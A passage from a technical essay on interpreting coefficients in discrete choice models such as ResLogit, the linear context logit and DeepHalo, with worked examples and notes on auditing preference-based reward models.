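h⁽ᵐ⁾ = h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ − ln(1 + exp(θ⁽ᵐ⁾h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾)),

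and the output of the last layer is W, the utility without its random error. Each layer has its own matrix. It also passes its input forward and subtracts a correction from it, an arrangement known as a skip connection. Skip connections come from image recognition, where they made very deep networks trainable.

One formula in Wong and Farooq's paper subtracts the corrections of all earlier layers again at every layer, so it appears to count them twice. The recursion above follows their general definition of a residual network, which counts each layer once. *Ordinal-ResLogit* (Kamal and Farooq, 2022) and *From GEV to ResLogit* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) do the same. Software can differ more from the published formula. For example, the ResLogit layer in pycmtensor, a package for estimating choice models, uses two weight matrices and two S-shaped (sigmoid) functions. It adds between 0 and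 1 to each utility, whereas the published formula only subtracts. An auditor should therefore work from the code that produced the model.

### The red and blue buses

Wong and Farooq illustrate the model with a car, a red bus and a blue bus, each with V = 1. The two entries of θ that link the buses equal 1, and all the others equal 0.

| Option | (θV)ᵢ | gᵢ | Multiplier of exp(Vᵢ) | Probability |
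|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| Each bus | 1 | −1.313 | 0.269 | 0.259 |

Raising the two entries from 1 to ln 3, about 1.10, would give the car exactly one half and each bus one quarter, instead of the plain logit's one third each. Wong and Farooq chose the weights by hand, so the example shows what ResLogit can represent, but not whether it would learn these weights from data.

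The correction also depends on the level of the utilities. Lowering all three from 1 to 0 leaves a plain logit's probabilities unchanged, but in ResLogit every (θV)ᵢ becomes zero, so the correction disappears and each option gets one third again. Raising all three to 2 increases the car's share to 0.677. The zero point of utility now matters, and a term that is the same for every option no longer cancels. In a reward model built this way, prompt difficulty could change which response wins even if it added the same amount to every V.

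The sign of θ is easy to misread. A positive entry between two options means that a higher V for one lowers the utility of the other. Ma and Seo (2025) confirm this in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models* by differentiating a similar one-layer model. Wong and Farooq nevertheless describe the 1 between the buses as a positive cross-effect. In their study of real trips, they take an entry of 1.55 between transit and cycling as evidence that better transit increases cycling. Under their formula, that entry means that improving one of the two modes makes the other less attractive, unless later layers undo the effect.

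### Zero weights and the identity matrix

With every entry of θ at zero, g is −ln 2 for all options. It cancels, and the model is a plain logit. Wong and Farooq say that the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, also gives a plain logit. It does not, because the utility then becomes

Wᵢ = Vᵢ − ln(1 + exp(Vᵢ)) = −ln(1 + exp(−Vᵢ)).

No option affects another, so IIA holds, as the paper states. But W can never exceed zero, and the differences between attractive options shrink. In the running example, one identity layer reduces the probability of preferring answer A from 0.574 to 0.522.

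Extra identity layers make the distortion worse. Each one adds 1 to exp(−W), so after M layers

exp(Wᵢ) = 1 / (M + exp(−Vᵢ)).

With 16 layers, the probability of A is 0.502. Wong and Farooq start training with identity matrices in every layer, so their deepest model starts far from the plain logit, with most of the differences between attractive options removed. Ma and Seo repeat the claim about the identity matrix when they describe ResLogit, but they avoid the problem in their own model. They put a factor of ½ inside the logarithm, which makes g zero when the weights are zero, and they start training with the weights at zero.

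### Trips in Montreal

Wong and Farooq's main test uses 60,365 trips that a smartphone app recorded in Montreal between September and December 2016. Travellers had seven options: car, bicycle, public transit, walking, car plus transit, and two categories for everything else. The researchers fitted the models to 70% of the trips and kept 30% for validation.

The plain logit has 138 coefficients. The best ResLogit adds 16 layers of 7 × 7 weights, for a total of 922 parameters. It has a log-likelihood of −13,121 (closer to zero is a better fit) and a validation accuracy of 76.73%, compared with −16,145 and 72.01% for the plain logit. The improvement outweighs the usual penalty for extra parameters. An ordinary 16-layer network without skip connections did worse than the plain logit, so depth alone does not explain the gain.

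Of the 26 coefficients that Wong and Farooq report for both models, 11 have opposite signs. They mark eight as statistically significant in both models, and three of these change sign: distance, walking time and speed, shown in the first three rows below.

| Coefficient | Plain logit | ResLogit, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trip distance, car | 0.354 | −0.113 |
| Trip time, walking | 0.863 | −0.752 |
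| Average speed, car | 0.988 | −0.024 |
| Trip distance, transit | 0.297 | 0.817 |
| Trip time, car | −0.627 | −0.397 |
| 8 to 10 a.m., car plus transit | −2.273 | 1.162 |
| 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., car plus transit | −2.540 | 1.618 |

Wong and Farooq interpret such changes as facts about Montreal that the plain logit had missed. They suggest that commuters drive to stations with large car parks in the morning rush, and that only ResLogit captures this. But this does not explain why the midday coefficient rises even more than the rush-hour one. They also attribute a positive weekend coefficient for cars to shopping and family visits, although it is statistically insignificant in their own table.

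The fitted model's response to distance changed along with its coefficient. An elasticity is the percentage change in an option's probability when an attribute rises by 1%. The elasticity of car use with respect to trip distance is 0.178 in the plain logit and −0.103 in ResLogit. Wong and Farooq also find that ResLogit's elasticity for cars is positive when trips are half as long and negative otherwise. Because the sign of the effect depends on trip length in this model, a single coefficient of −0.113 cannot describe how distance affects car use.

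With ResLogit, the standard error for car distance falls from 0.007 to 0.001, and Wong and Farooq take the generally smaller errors as evidence that its estimates are more reliable. They also caution that they can give "no general guarantees" about the precision of standard errors in heavily biased models, which they say include regularised neural networks. They call their robust standard errors, which do not assume a correct model, reliable but approximate. For the weekend coefficient on cars, the robust standard error is 1.157 and the ordinary one is 0.006, a difference of nearly 200 times, so the assumption that the model is correct deserves little trust.

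Neither kind of standard error accounts for the choice of how many layers to use. Wong and Farooq divide the trip-time term for cars by the term for leaving between 8 and 10 a.m. This ratio is 3.07 in the plain logit, and −0.18, 0.08, −0.26 and 0.75 with two, four, eight and 16 layers. They emphasise that the ratios vary less across the day once the model has residual layers, but acknowledge that the values may not be entirely stable. Because the ratio changes sign three times between two and 16 layers, an auditor cannot treat it as a finding about travellers.

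### The total effect of a coefficient

A coefficient in ResLogit influences choices only after V has passed through the network. For one layer, differentiation gives the effect of an attribute with coefficient β that belongs to option i alone:

- total effect on option i's own utility = β × (1 − θᵢᵢ·σ((θV)ᵢ))
- effect on a rival j's utility = −β × θⱼᵢ·σ((θV)ⱼ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The bracket in the first line is the factor that converts a coefficient into a total effect. When Vᵢ = 1 and the off-diagonal entries are zero, it takes these values:

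| θᵢᵢ | Factor | Total effect if β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.269 | 1.269 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | −0.762 | −0.762 |

In the running example, answer A has V = 1 and accuracy has a coefficient of 1.0. If the diagonal entry were 2, making A slightly more accurate would lower its utility, but an auditor reading the coefficient would report that the model rewards accuracy.

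In a one-layer model, this reversal requires a diagonal entry above 1, because σ never reaches 1. An auditor can therefore rule out this reversal in an attribute's effect on its own option by checking that no diagonal entry exceeds 1. When the entry is 2 and the off-diagonal entries are zero, the reversal happens at every V above zero, so the coefficient has the right sign only for unattractive options. With several layers, checking the diagonal is not enough, because a change in one option can affect a rival in the first layer, and the rival can then affect the original option in the second.

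The size of a coefficient is even less reliable. At the 16-layer starting point that Wong and Farooq use, the factor multiplying the coefficient is about 0.022 when V = 1, so a coefficient of 1.0 has a total effect of only about 0.022.

Choices depend on differences between utilities, so the auditor should also compute how an attribute changes the gap between two options. For options i and j it is

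β × (1 − θᵢᵢ·σ((θV)ᵢ) + θⱼᵢ·σ((θV)ⱼ)).

If all the rows of θ are identical, the last two terms cancel and the model predicts exactly what a plain logit would, however large the entries are. The total effect on an option's own utility could then have the opposite sign from the coefficient, even though every choice would still follow the coefficient's sign.

The data may not even determine the coefficients. Suppose the diagonal entries are all 2 and the others zero. Then

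Wᵢ = Vᵢ − ln(1 + exp(2Vᵢ)) = −ln(exp(Vᵢ) + exp(−Vᵢ)),

which stays the same when Vᵢ becomes −Vᵢ. Reversing the sign of every coefficient would not change a single prediction. Sizes have the same problem. A model with diagonal entries of 0.5 predicts exactly the same choices as one with half the coefficients and diagonal entries of −1.

Wong and Farooq argue that skip connections make the coefficients identifiable, because the training signal always has a direct path to them. That path helps an optimiser find a model that fits, but it does not rule out another model with different coefficients that fits equally well.

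### Why some trade-off ratios survive

The network does not change the trade-off ratio between two attributes of the same option. It receives only Vᵢ, so a given change in Vᵢ has the same effect whether it came from accuracy or agreement. Both coefficients are therefore multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when one total effect is divided by the other. With a factor of −0.762, the total effects are −0.762 for accuracy and −0.381 for agreement, so both signs are wrong but the ratio of agreement to accuracy is still 0.5.

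The argument works for any number of layers and for large changes as well as small ones. If a response loses half a unit of accuracy and gains one unit of agreement, V stays the same and so does everything the network computes from it. The ratio is also the same for both models in each equivalent pair above, because one model's coefficients are the other's multiplied by a single number.

An auditor can also still conclude that an attribute cannot affect any choice if its coefficient is exactly zero in every option's linear part. A small but nonzero coefficient is weaker evidence of no effect, because a large negative diagonal entry could magnify it.

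This protection also limits ResLogit, which can change the relationship between V and choice only in the same way for every attribute. It cannot capture that length helps in an explanation and hurts in a reply to a request for a date unless the analyst writes that interaction into V. If annotators trade accuracy against agreement differently on medical questions and on poems, ResLogit will give one ratio for both, which describes the fitted model exactly but may describe the annotators badly.

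The result also fails for attributes that several options share. Trip distance is the same whether the traveller drives or takes transit, but it has a separate coefficient for each mode. Changing the distance changes several V's at once, and the network combines them. Suppose a one-layer model covers car, transit and walking, with walking's V fixed at zero. The only non-zero entry of θ is a 1, through which transit's utility affects the car's. Transit's V is currently 0, so σ is 0.5.

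| Attribute | Car coefficient | Transit coefficient | Total effect on car's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 |
| Trip time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 |

The ratio of the car's coefficients is 0.5, but the ratio of the total effects is −0.33. Distance makes the car less attractive even though the car's distance coefficient is positive. Inspecting the diagonal of θ does not reveal this because the diagonal is zero.

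Subtracting transit's coefficients from the car's and changing the 1 in θ to −1 gives a second model that makes identical predictions for every trip. The car's coefficient on distance changes from 0.2 to −0.4. An auditor would report that people prefer to drive on long trips if given the first model, and the opposite if given the second, and no amount of data could show which report is correct.

All the attributes in the Montreal study are of this shared kind. Distance, time of day and purpose describe the trip, so the guarantee about ratios covers none of the published coefficients. The app also recorded one duration and one average speed per trip, for whichever mode the traveller used. An average speed of 40 km/h rules out walking, for example, so speed partly reveals the choice the model is meant to predict. The walking-time coefficient does not measure how much people mind a longer walk,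 because the data lack walking times for trips made by other modes.

In a reward model, length, accuracy and agreement are attributes of each response, which helps an auditor interested in their trade-offs. The user's nationality and the topic of the prompt are the same for all the responses. If the coefficient on nationality is zero for one response, that response's utility could still depend on nationality through the other responses.

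### Later ResLogit models

LiTrans, Farooq's laboratory, describes ResLogit models as "fully interpretable". Its later studies give reasons to doubt this, beginning with the statistics that readers use to judge coefficients. Kamal and Farooq adapt ResLogit to ordered categories, such as short, medium and long trips. On 45,547 London trips, their model predicts the distance category with 81.89% accuracy, compared with 55.97% for an ordinary ordered logit. On 2,291 street crossings in virtual reality, it does no better than the ordered logit, with 61.19% accuracy compared with 61.92%.

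In the street-crossing data, the coefficient on fully automated traffic goes from 0.598 in the ordered logit to −0.048 in Ordinal-ResLogit. Only the second estimate is statistically significant. That would normally be a reason to prefer it, but Kamal and Farooq report that their t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) depend considerably on the batch size, the number of examples the optimiser uses in each step. A training setting should not determine how strong the evidence is. On the London data, one t-statistic exceeds 500.

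The London study also has a coefficient whose sign does not show how the predictions change. Driving cost has a positive coefficient for all five distance categories, but as cost rises, the model first favours long trips, then medium ones, and above about 12 dollars a mixture of medium and short ones. Kamal and Farooq suggest that higher costs encourage people to choose more distant destinations. A simpler explanation is that longer drives cost more. *Copula-ResLogit* (2026), a later extension that models travel mode and distance together, reports that higher transit costs lead people to choose closer destinations.

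*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) points out that coefficients in hybrid models, including ResLogit, describe relationships in the observed data, not how related attributes would adjust if someone deliberately changed one of them. Training a language model on a reward is such a change, so even a correct total effect would not predict everything that training does.

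Al-Haideri and Farooq use a more demanding method for standard errors, refitting their model to resampled clusters of observations. The model describes how pedestrians near automated vehicles change speed and direction, with nine possible moves at each step. Only two of its eight coefficients are statistically significant under this method, those on the distance and direction to the pedestrian's destination. The coefficient on slowing down is 1.09 with a standard error of 1.26, so even its sign is uncertain. They still offer behavioural explanations for the signs of the six coefficients that are not significant.

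The study's comparison of fit doesn't isolate the cross-effects either. ResLogit's average log-likelihood per step is −1.716, and the plain logit's is −2.147, barely better than the −2.197 of random guessing among nine moves. But the plain logit omits the two destination attributes, which surely account for some of ResLogit's improvement. They are unusually informative because the study defines the destination as the last place where the pedestrian was recorded.

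Ma and Seo claim only that their hybrid partially preserves interpretability. They model drivers in Tokyo choosing the next road at each junction, and adding a ResLogit-style neural term raises the log-likelihood from −173,419 to −64,134. The coefficient on speed falls from 0.087 to −0.007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and becomes positive again when they penalise large weights in the network. The coefficients on travel time and right turns keep their signs. Dividing the right-turn coefficient by the travel-time coefficient shows that drivers dislike a right turn, which in Japan crosses oncoming traffic, as much as 2.2 extra minutes of driving in the plain model and 2.7 in the hybrid.

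## Cross-effects written in named attributes

ResLogit lets options affect one another only through their total utilities, so an auditor may learn from it that one option makes another less attractive, but not which attribute is responsible. In other choice models, the cross-effect is a function of the attributes themselves. The simplest of these, the linear context logit, has a readable number for every pair of attributes, such as how much the average length of the answers on offer changes the weight on accuracy. But an attribute no longer has a single coefficient, because its weight depends on the other options.

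### The linear context logit

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, start from a plain logit and let its coefficients shift with the choice set, the set of options a person chooses from. They assume that each option contributes separately to the shift, that its contribution is linear in its attributes, and that it gets diluted as the set grows. The utility is then

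Uᵢ = (β + A·x̄)ᵀxᵢ + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the list of option i's attributes, x̄ is the average of those lists over the choice set (including option i), and A is a square matrix. A_pq is how much the weight on attribute p changes when the average of attribute q rises by one unit. If every entry of A is zero, the model is a plain logit.

Their example is a choice between restaurants based on price, speed of service and wine list, each measured from an average of zero. The base weights are −1 on price, 1 on speed and 1 on wine. A has two nonzero entries, which lower the weight on speed by 1 and raise the weight on wine by 1 for each unit increase in the average price of the options. When both restaurants are cheap, with a price of −1, the weight on speed is 2 and the weight on wine is 0. When both are expensive, with a price of 1, the weight on speed is 0 and the weight on wine is 2.

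This model is easier to fit than ResLogit because its likelihood has a single peak. But the number of parameters grows quickly: three attributes require 12, and the 89 behaviours in Gaebler and colleagues' linear reward would require 8,010. Identifying the parameters for d attributes also requires at least d + 1 choice sets whose average attribute values differ in enough independent directions. Thirteen social-network datasets pass Tomlinson and Benson's exact test for identification, but only three of seven datasets on other subjects do. For the other four, a penalty on large weights selects one of many solutions that fit equally well, so an auditor should not treat its weights as facts about the people who made the choices.

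### Sushi, hotels and cars

Four of those seven datasets show statistically significant context effects. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each model, where lower is better, and the improvement per choice.

| Dataset | Choices | Largest choice set | Plain logit | Linear context logit | Gain per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 9,821 | 9,773 | 0.010 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 276,593 | 38 | 839,505 | 837,649 | 0.007 |
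| Shapes of voting districts | 5,376 | 2 | 3,426 | 3,278 | 0.028 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 4,654 | 6 | 7,393 | 6,733 | 0.142 |

The sushi data are the most trustworthy, since each respondent ranked ten pieces chosen at random from a hundred. The clearest effect in these data is that a menu with more oily sushi makes people more averse to oiliness. Its entry is −0.20 in the full matrix and −0.26 when Tomlinson and Benson set every other entry of A to zero. The largest entry in the full matrix, −0.28 for popularity on popularity, shrinks to −0.11 in the same test and is no longer significant, so an auditor who ranked the entries by size alone would have put a doubtful effect first.

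On Expedia, the weight on price becomes more negative when the hotels on offer have good locations or good reviews. It becomes less negative when many are on promotion or have high star ratings. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that promotion tags may make people feel better about choosing an expensive hotel, but caution that Expedia picks which hotels to show and may already be responding to what the customer wants.

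The car data show how misleading such effects can be. The largest entries include 1.06 for trucks on trucks and 0.94 for vans on vans, as if seeing more trucks made people want one. Tomlinson and Benson found in the original description of the survey that its designers had shown each household vehicles similar to the one it planned to buy, so people who wanted trucks saw more trucks. McFadden and Train's paper on mixed logits, which used the same data, does not mention this.

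Held-out predictions show the same pattern. Among the seven datasets, the linear context logit predicts significantly better than a plain logit only for the hotels and the alternative-fuel cars, the two whose choice sets depended on what people wanted. It does no better on the sushi data. All 13 social network datasets, whose choice sets were also not randomly assigned, show significant effects, and the model predicts new connections significantly better in nine of them. In several, shared contacts matter more when people choose new connections from a popular group.

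### A coefficient needs a reference point

Suppose length, in hundreds of words, has a coefficient β = 1, and each additional hundred words in the answers' average length x̄ shifts the weight on length by a = −0.5. The weight on length is then 1 − 0.5x̄.

| Average length of the answers | Weight on length |
|---|---|
| 0 words | 1.0 |
| 200 words | 0.0 |
| 300 words | −0.5 |

The coefficient of 1 describes a choice among empty answers, which no annotator ever faces. If the auditor measures length from 300 words instead of from zero, the coefficient becomes −0.5 and every prediction stays the same. To see why, write x = x′ + m, where m is the new zero point:

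(β + a·x̄)x = (β + a·m + a·x̄′)(x′ + m).

The part multiplied by the final m is equal for all options, so it cancels, leaving the same model with the coefficient β + a·m. With several attributes, the coefficients become β + A·m, where A does not change. Moving the zero point of an attribute can reverse the sign of its coefficient in this model, whereas it has no effect on the coefficient in a plain logit.

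Tomlinson and Benson centre every attribute by subtracting its mean across the dataset. Each coefficient then gives an attribute's weight in a choice set with average attributes. The convention is sensible, but the coefficients still depend on the dataset. If developers collect new comparisons between longer answers and centre again, the coefficient on length changes even if annotators' tastes stay the same.

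In the linear context logit, trade-off ratios also depend on the choice set. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.0, and agreement has a base weight of 0.5 that rises by 0.5 for each unit of the answers' average accuracy. The ratio of agreement's weight to accuracy's is then 0.5 when average accuracy is 0, and 1.0 when it is 1. An auditor therefore has to state which choice set a ratio refers to. ResLogit keeps this ratio fixed.

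Changing one option also changes the average, so even the weight for a given choice set does not give the total effect. Length can therefore have an effect even when its weight is zero. In the length example, answers of 300 and 100 words average 200 words, so the weight on length is zero and neither answer has an advantage. Adding 100 words to the longer answer moves the average to 250 words and the weight to −0.25, which puts the longer answer 0.75 behind. Adding the words to the shorter answer instead puts the shorter answer 0.25 ahead.

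For the gap between options i and j, among n options, the effect of a small rise in attribute p of option i is

(β + A·x̄)_p + (1/n) Σ_r A_rp (x_ir − x_jr).

Before claiming that an attribute has no effect, an auditor has to check its coefficient, its row of A (which changes its own weight) and its column of A (through which it changes the weights on other attributes). If all three are zero, the attribute cannot affect any choice in the model.

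Tomlinson and Benson's second model, the decomposed linear context logit, is even harder to interpret through a single coefficient per attribute. It mixes d logits, one for each attribute's context effects. Each logit has its own base coefficients, so every attribute has d of them.

### Averaging over choice sets

The reference-point problem affects any model with interactions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a regression with the terms X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂ can be rewritten around any pair of reference values. If all three coefficients are 1, moving both reference values from 0 to −1 removes the separate effects of X₁ and X₂ without changing the predictions.

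The functional ANOVA decomposition fixes the reference by dividing a function into a constant, a main effect of each variable, and interactions. An interaction may contain only variation that fewer variables cannot explain. For a table of values, the procedure subtracts each row's weighted average from that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's variable. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until the weighted average of every row and column is zero. The weights are the frequencies with which the combinations occur.

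Suppose agreement adds 1 to a response's utility, but only when the rival response is accurate.

| | Rival inaccurate | Rival accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Response disagrees with the user | 0 | 0 |
| Response agrees with the user | 0 | 1 |

If half of all rivals are accurate, regardless of whether the response agrees with the user, the rows average 0 and 0.5, so agreement has a main effect of 0.5. If a better language model writes the responses and 80% of rivals are accurate, the main effect rises to 0.8, even though annotators' tastes are the same. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects have meaning only relative to a distribution of data.

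Political scientists have the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between profiles, such as two candidates, with randomly varied attributes. They usually report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the profile's other attributes and over the competing profiles. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) point out that most experiments weight all profiles equally, and that the result depends critically on this choice. An auditor of a reward model could average over the annotators' comparisons or over the responses a language model produces during training. The second average is more relevant to what training encourages, but it changes as training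 proceeds.

Centring is a shortcut to this decomposition. It gives both variables a mean of zero, but as *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes, their product is a pure interaction only if they are also uncorrelated. In the linear context logit, an option's length and the average length of its choice set are always correlated, because the option is part of the average. With n independent options the correlation is 1/√n, or 0.71 for a pair. Some of the apparent effect of length on length is therefore ordinary curvature, and in two-option data all of it is.

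Correlated attributes also make the decomposition harder to compute. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives an explicit construction for continuous variables, but it requires every combination of values within their ranges to have some minimum probability. Text attributes can easily break this condition. For example, a response cannot both refuse a request and follow all of its instructions.

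### DeepHalo and the order of an interaction

The linear context logit adds up the influence of each option separately. It has no term for the joint influence of two options on a third. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network for such joint effects but control how many options can interact. They start from a decomposition of the utility of option j in choice set S:

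u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + Σ v_j({k, l}) + …

The first term is j's own utility. The first sum runs over single rivals k, the second over pairs of rivals, and so on up to all the rivals together. Each term follows from the utilities by inclusion and exclusion: take the utility with all the rivals in the group present, then subtract whatever the smaller groups already explain. For two rivals,

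v_j({k, l}) = u_j({j, k, l}) − u_j({j, k}) − u_j({j, l}) + u_j({j}).

For example, suppose answer A has a utility of 1.0 alone, 0.8 beside B, 1.1 beside C and 1.2 beside both. B's pairwise effect on A is −0.2 and C's is +0.1. The joint effect of B and C is 1.2 − 0.8 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 0.3.

Three well-known departures from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) correspond to signs in this decomposition:

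- Decoy effect: a clearly worse option k makes j look better, so v_j({k}) is positive.
- Similarity effect: a near-duplicate k takes choices from j, so v_j({k}) is negative. The red and blue buses are an example.
- Compromise effect: two extreme options k and l make the one between them more attractive, so v_j({k, l}) is positive.

According to Tomlinson and Benson, a positive entry on the diagonal of A is consistent with a decoy effect, and a negative entry is consistent with a similarity effect. They leave the compromise effect to future work.

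DeepHalo first turns each option's attributes into an embedding. In each layer, the network averages information from all the options' current embeddings, multiplies this average by a transformation of option j's original embedding, and adds the result to j's current embedding. In the first layer, each term in the average involves one option, so the product combines j with one rival. By the second layer, the terms already involve pairs, so the product can bring in another rival. Each layer adds one order of interaction. A variant that squares the embeddings doubles the order with each layer after the first.

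This count is exact only if the divisor in the average stays fixed when options drop out. Suppose a one-layer network gives each rival a contribution of −0.6, divided by the number of options, and option j has no other source of utility. Then j's utility is −0.6/2 = −0.3 with one rival and −1.2/3 = −0.4 with two. Inclusion-exclusion gives a joint effect of −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = +0.2, which looks like a compromise effect but comes only from the change of divisor.

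The data also do not identify the individual terms, because adding the same amount to every option's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but they do identify how a group of options changes the utility difference between two others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up split the market equally when they are the only options, but when Pepsi joins them, Coke gets 1% and 7-Up 50%. Pepsi's presence lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's by ln 50, or about 3.9. A two-layer DeepHalo trained on 2,000 simulated choices per set recovers the direction of this effect.

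The most useful DeepHalo experiment for an auditor compares two ways to get a readable low-order model. One limits DeepHalo to second-order interactions from the start. The other trains an ordinary network, decomposes it afterwards and discards the higher orders. On synthetic data with no true interactions above the second order, the limited DeepHalo has a negative log-likelihood of 0.092. The ordinary network does about as well with all its terms (0.091), but much worse when truncated to second order (0.764). Its low-order terms fit the data only in combination with high-order terms that offset them, so they mislead when read alone.

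Real choices may need only a few orders of cross-effects. On shopping trips in San Francisco, DeepHalo's negative log-likelihood per choice on test data is 1.5339 when limited to second order and 1.5331 with all orders. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure to compare DeepHalo with ResLogit and RUMnet on two larger datasets with attributes. RUMnet is a neural model in which options do not affect one another's utility.

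| Dataset | Plain logit | RUMnet | ResLogit | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.572 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo predicts best, but RUMnet, which has no cross-effects, achieves 82% of DeepHalo's improvement over the plain logit on the London trips and 48% on the hotels. Beating a plain logit is therefore weak evidence that options influence one another.

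DeepHalo's last step is a weighted sum, as in a logit, with weights also written β. But these weights multiply unnamed embedding coordinates, as in a typical reward model, so none of them is a coefficient on price. An auditor can find out whether a third hotel changes the choice between two others. To learn how price affects choices, the auditor has to change it in particular choice sets and recompute the utilities.

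### Choice sets that depend on the chooser

The truck buyers are an example of choice-set confounding, as described in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021). People with different tastes see different options, so the options appear to affect their tastes.

In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat one time in four, and the rest are dog people, who choose the dog three times in four. Nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, and the rest also see a fish. For dog people the proportions are reversed. Cat people and dog people are then equally common among those who see two animals, and the dog's share is 50%. Among those who see three, 90% are dog people, and the dog's share is 70%. If everyone saw the same animals, the dog's share would be 62.5% with or without the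 fish, but here the fish appears to be a decoy that makes dogs more attractive.

Without information about the choosers, choice data cannot in general distinguish a true context effect from a confounded one. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a population of ordinary logit choosers, with suitably assigned choice sets, can produce any pattern of choice probabilities.

They also prove that a recommender system can produce something very close to a linear context logit. Suppose each person's tastes are a point in attribute space, drawn from a normal distribution, and the system samples k options around that point. The average of the options then reveals the person's tastes. For a single attribute, the typical person who sees a given choice set behaves as if

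a = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/k),

where σ₀² is the variance of tastes and σ² is the variance of the options around them. With both variances at 1 and four options, a is 0.8. An auditor would report a strong context effect in a population that has none.

Travel surveys from San Francisco show the problem. When a logit leaves out the travellers' characteristics, adding pairwise context effects improves the log-likelihood by 85 for work trips and 96 for shopping trips, both highly significant. When the characteristics are included, the improvements fall to 20 and 29 and are no longer significant. The people who prepared the data had inferred the choice sets from these characteristics. For example, walking was an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Zhang and colleagues use these surveys, without the characteristics, as evidence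 that high-order context effects matter. DeepHalo's better fit on this data may only reflect which options each traveller had.

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt several corrections from causal inference.

- Inverse probability weighting: estimate how likely each kind of person was to see each choice set, and give more weight to choices from unlikely sets. The recorded characteristics must explain how the sets came about, and every set must have some chance of reaching every kind of person.
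- Regression: put the characteristics into the utility. They must then account for all the differences in taste, which is usually harder to satisfy.
- Doubly robust estimation: use both, so that the result holds if either set of assumptions does, at the cost of noisier estimates.
- Clustering: if there are no recorded characteristics, group people by the options they saw and fit a logit to each group. This only gives predictions for people already in the data.

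On the Expedia bookings, weighting moves the negative coefficient on price much closer to zero. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that customers who see only hotels that already suit them tend to take the cheapest, so price looks more important than it would among random hotels. Weighting also reduces the strong context effects involving price but does not remove them. Regression barely changes the evidence for context effects, probably because party size and length of stay are weak predictors of taste in hotels.

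Preference data for reward models can have the same flaw. Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, so the answers they compare depend on who they are. If people who like detail ask questions that get long answers, a linear context logit could wrongly indicate that long answers raise the weight on length. Developers can avoid this more easily than a hotel site can, by assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random.

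### Better predictions, worse weights

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues instead take the form of the cross-effects from psychology. They build on a theory in which people have stable preferences but perceive them imperfectly. A person gets a noisy impression of each option's utility and noisy comparisons of the options on each attribute, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. This produces decoy effects, because learning that one option beats another on several attributes is evidence that it is good. The exact calculation is too slow for fitting, so they train neural networks to approximate it and call the result CRCS. A second version, LC-CRCS, adds the linear context logit's term A·x̄ to the weights.

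They test the models on the voting-district data, in which people judged which of two districts was more compact. Other participants had ranked six sets of districts, which gives an independent check on the fitted weights. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between these rankings and the ones the weights imply, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood on held-out choices | Agreement with separate rankings (τ) |
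|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| LC-CRCS | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The linear context logit predicts choices better than CRCS, but its weights agree much less with what people said when they ranked the districts. Six sets of rankings are a small sample, and the context logit's base weights leave out whatever its matrix A captures. Still, an auditor who chose between these two models by predictive fit would have chosen the less accurate account of what people value.

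## Checking what pairwise comparisons can reveal

Reward models mostly learn from pairs of responses with no fixed identity. Pairs contain much less information about cross-effects than the larger choice sets in travel and hotel data. In pairs, many cross-effects are indistinguishable from an ordinary curved utility. A reward model cannot express the rest because it gives each response a single score.

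### ResLogit for two unlabelled responses

"Response A" and "response B" are only positions on an annotator's screen, so swapping the responses should swap their utilities and change nothing else. ResLogit's matrix θ must then have one number, a, in both diagonal entries and another, b, in both off-diagonal entries. Sixteen layers need 32 weights instead of the 784 in the Montreal model. With one layer,

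W_A = V_A − ln(1 + exp(aV_A + bV_B))

W_B = V_B − ln(1 + exp(aV_B + bV_A)).

The expressions inside the two exponentials differ by (a − b)(V_A − V_B). The function ln(1 + exp(z)) has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, so the two corrections differ by a fraction s of that amount, where s lies strictly between 0 and 1. Therefore

W_A − W_B = (V_A − V_B) × (1 − (a − b)s).

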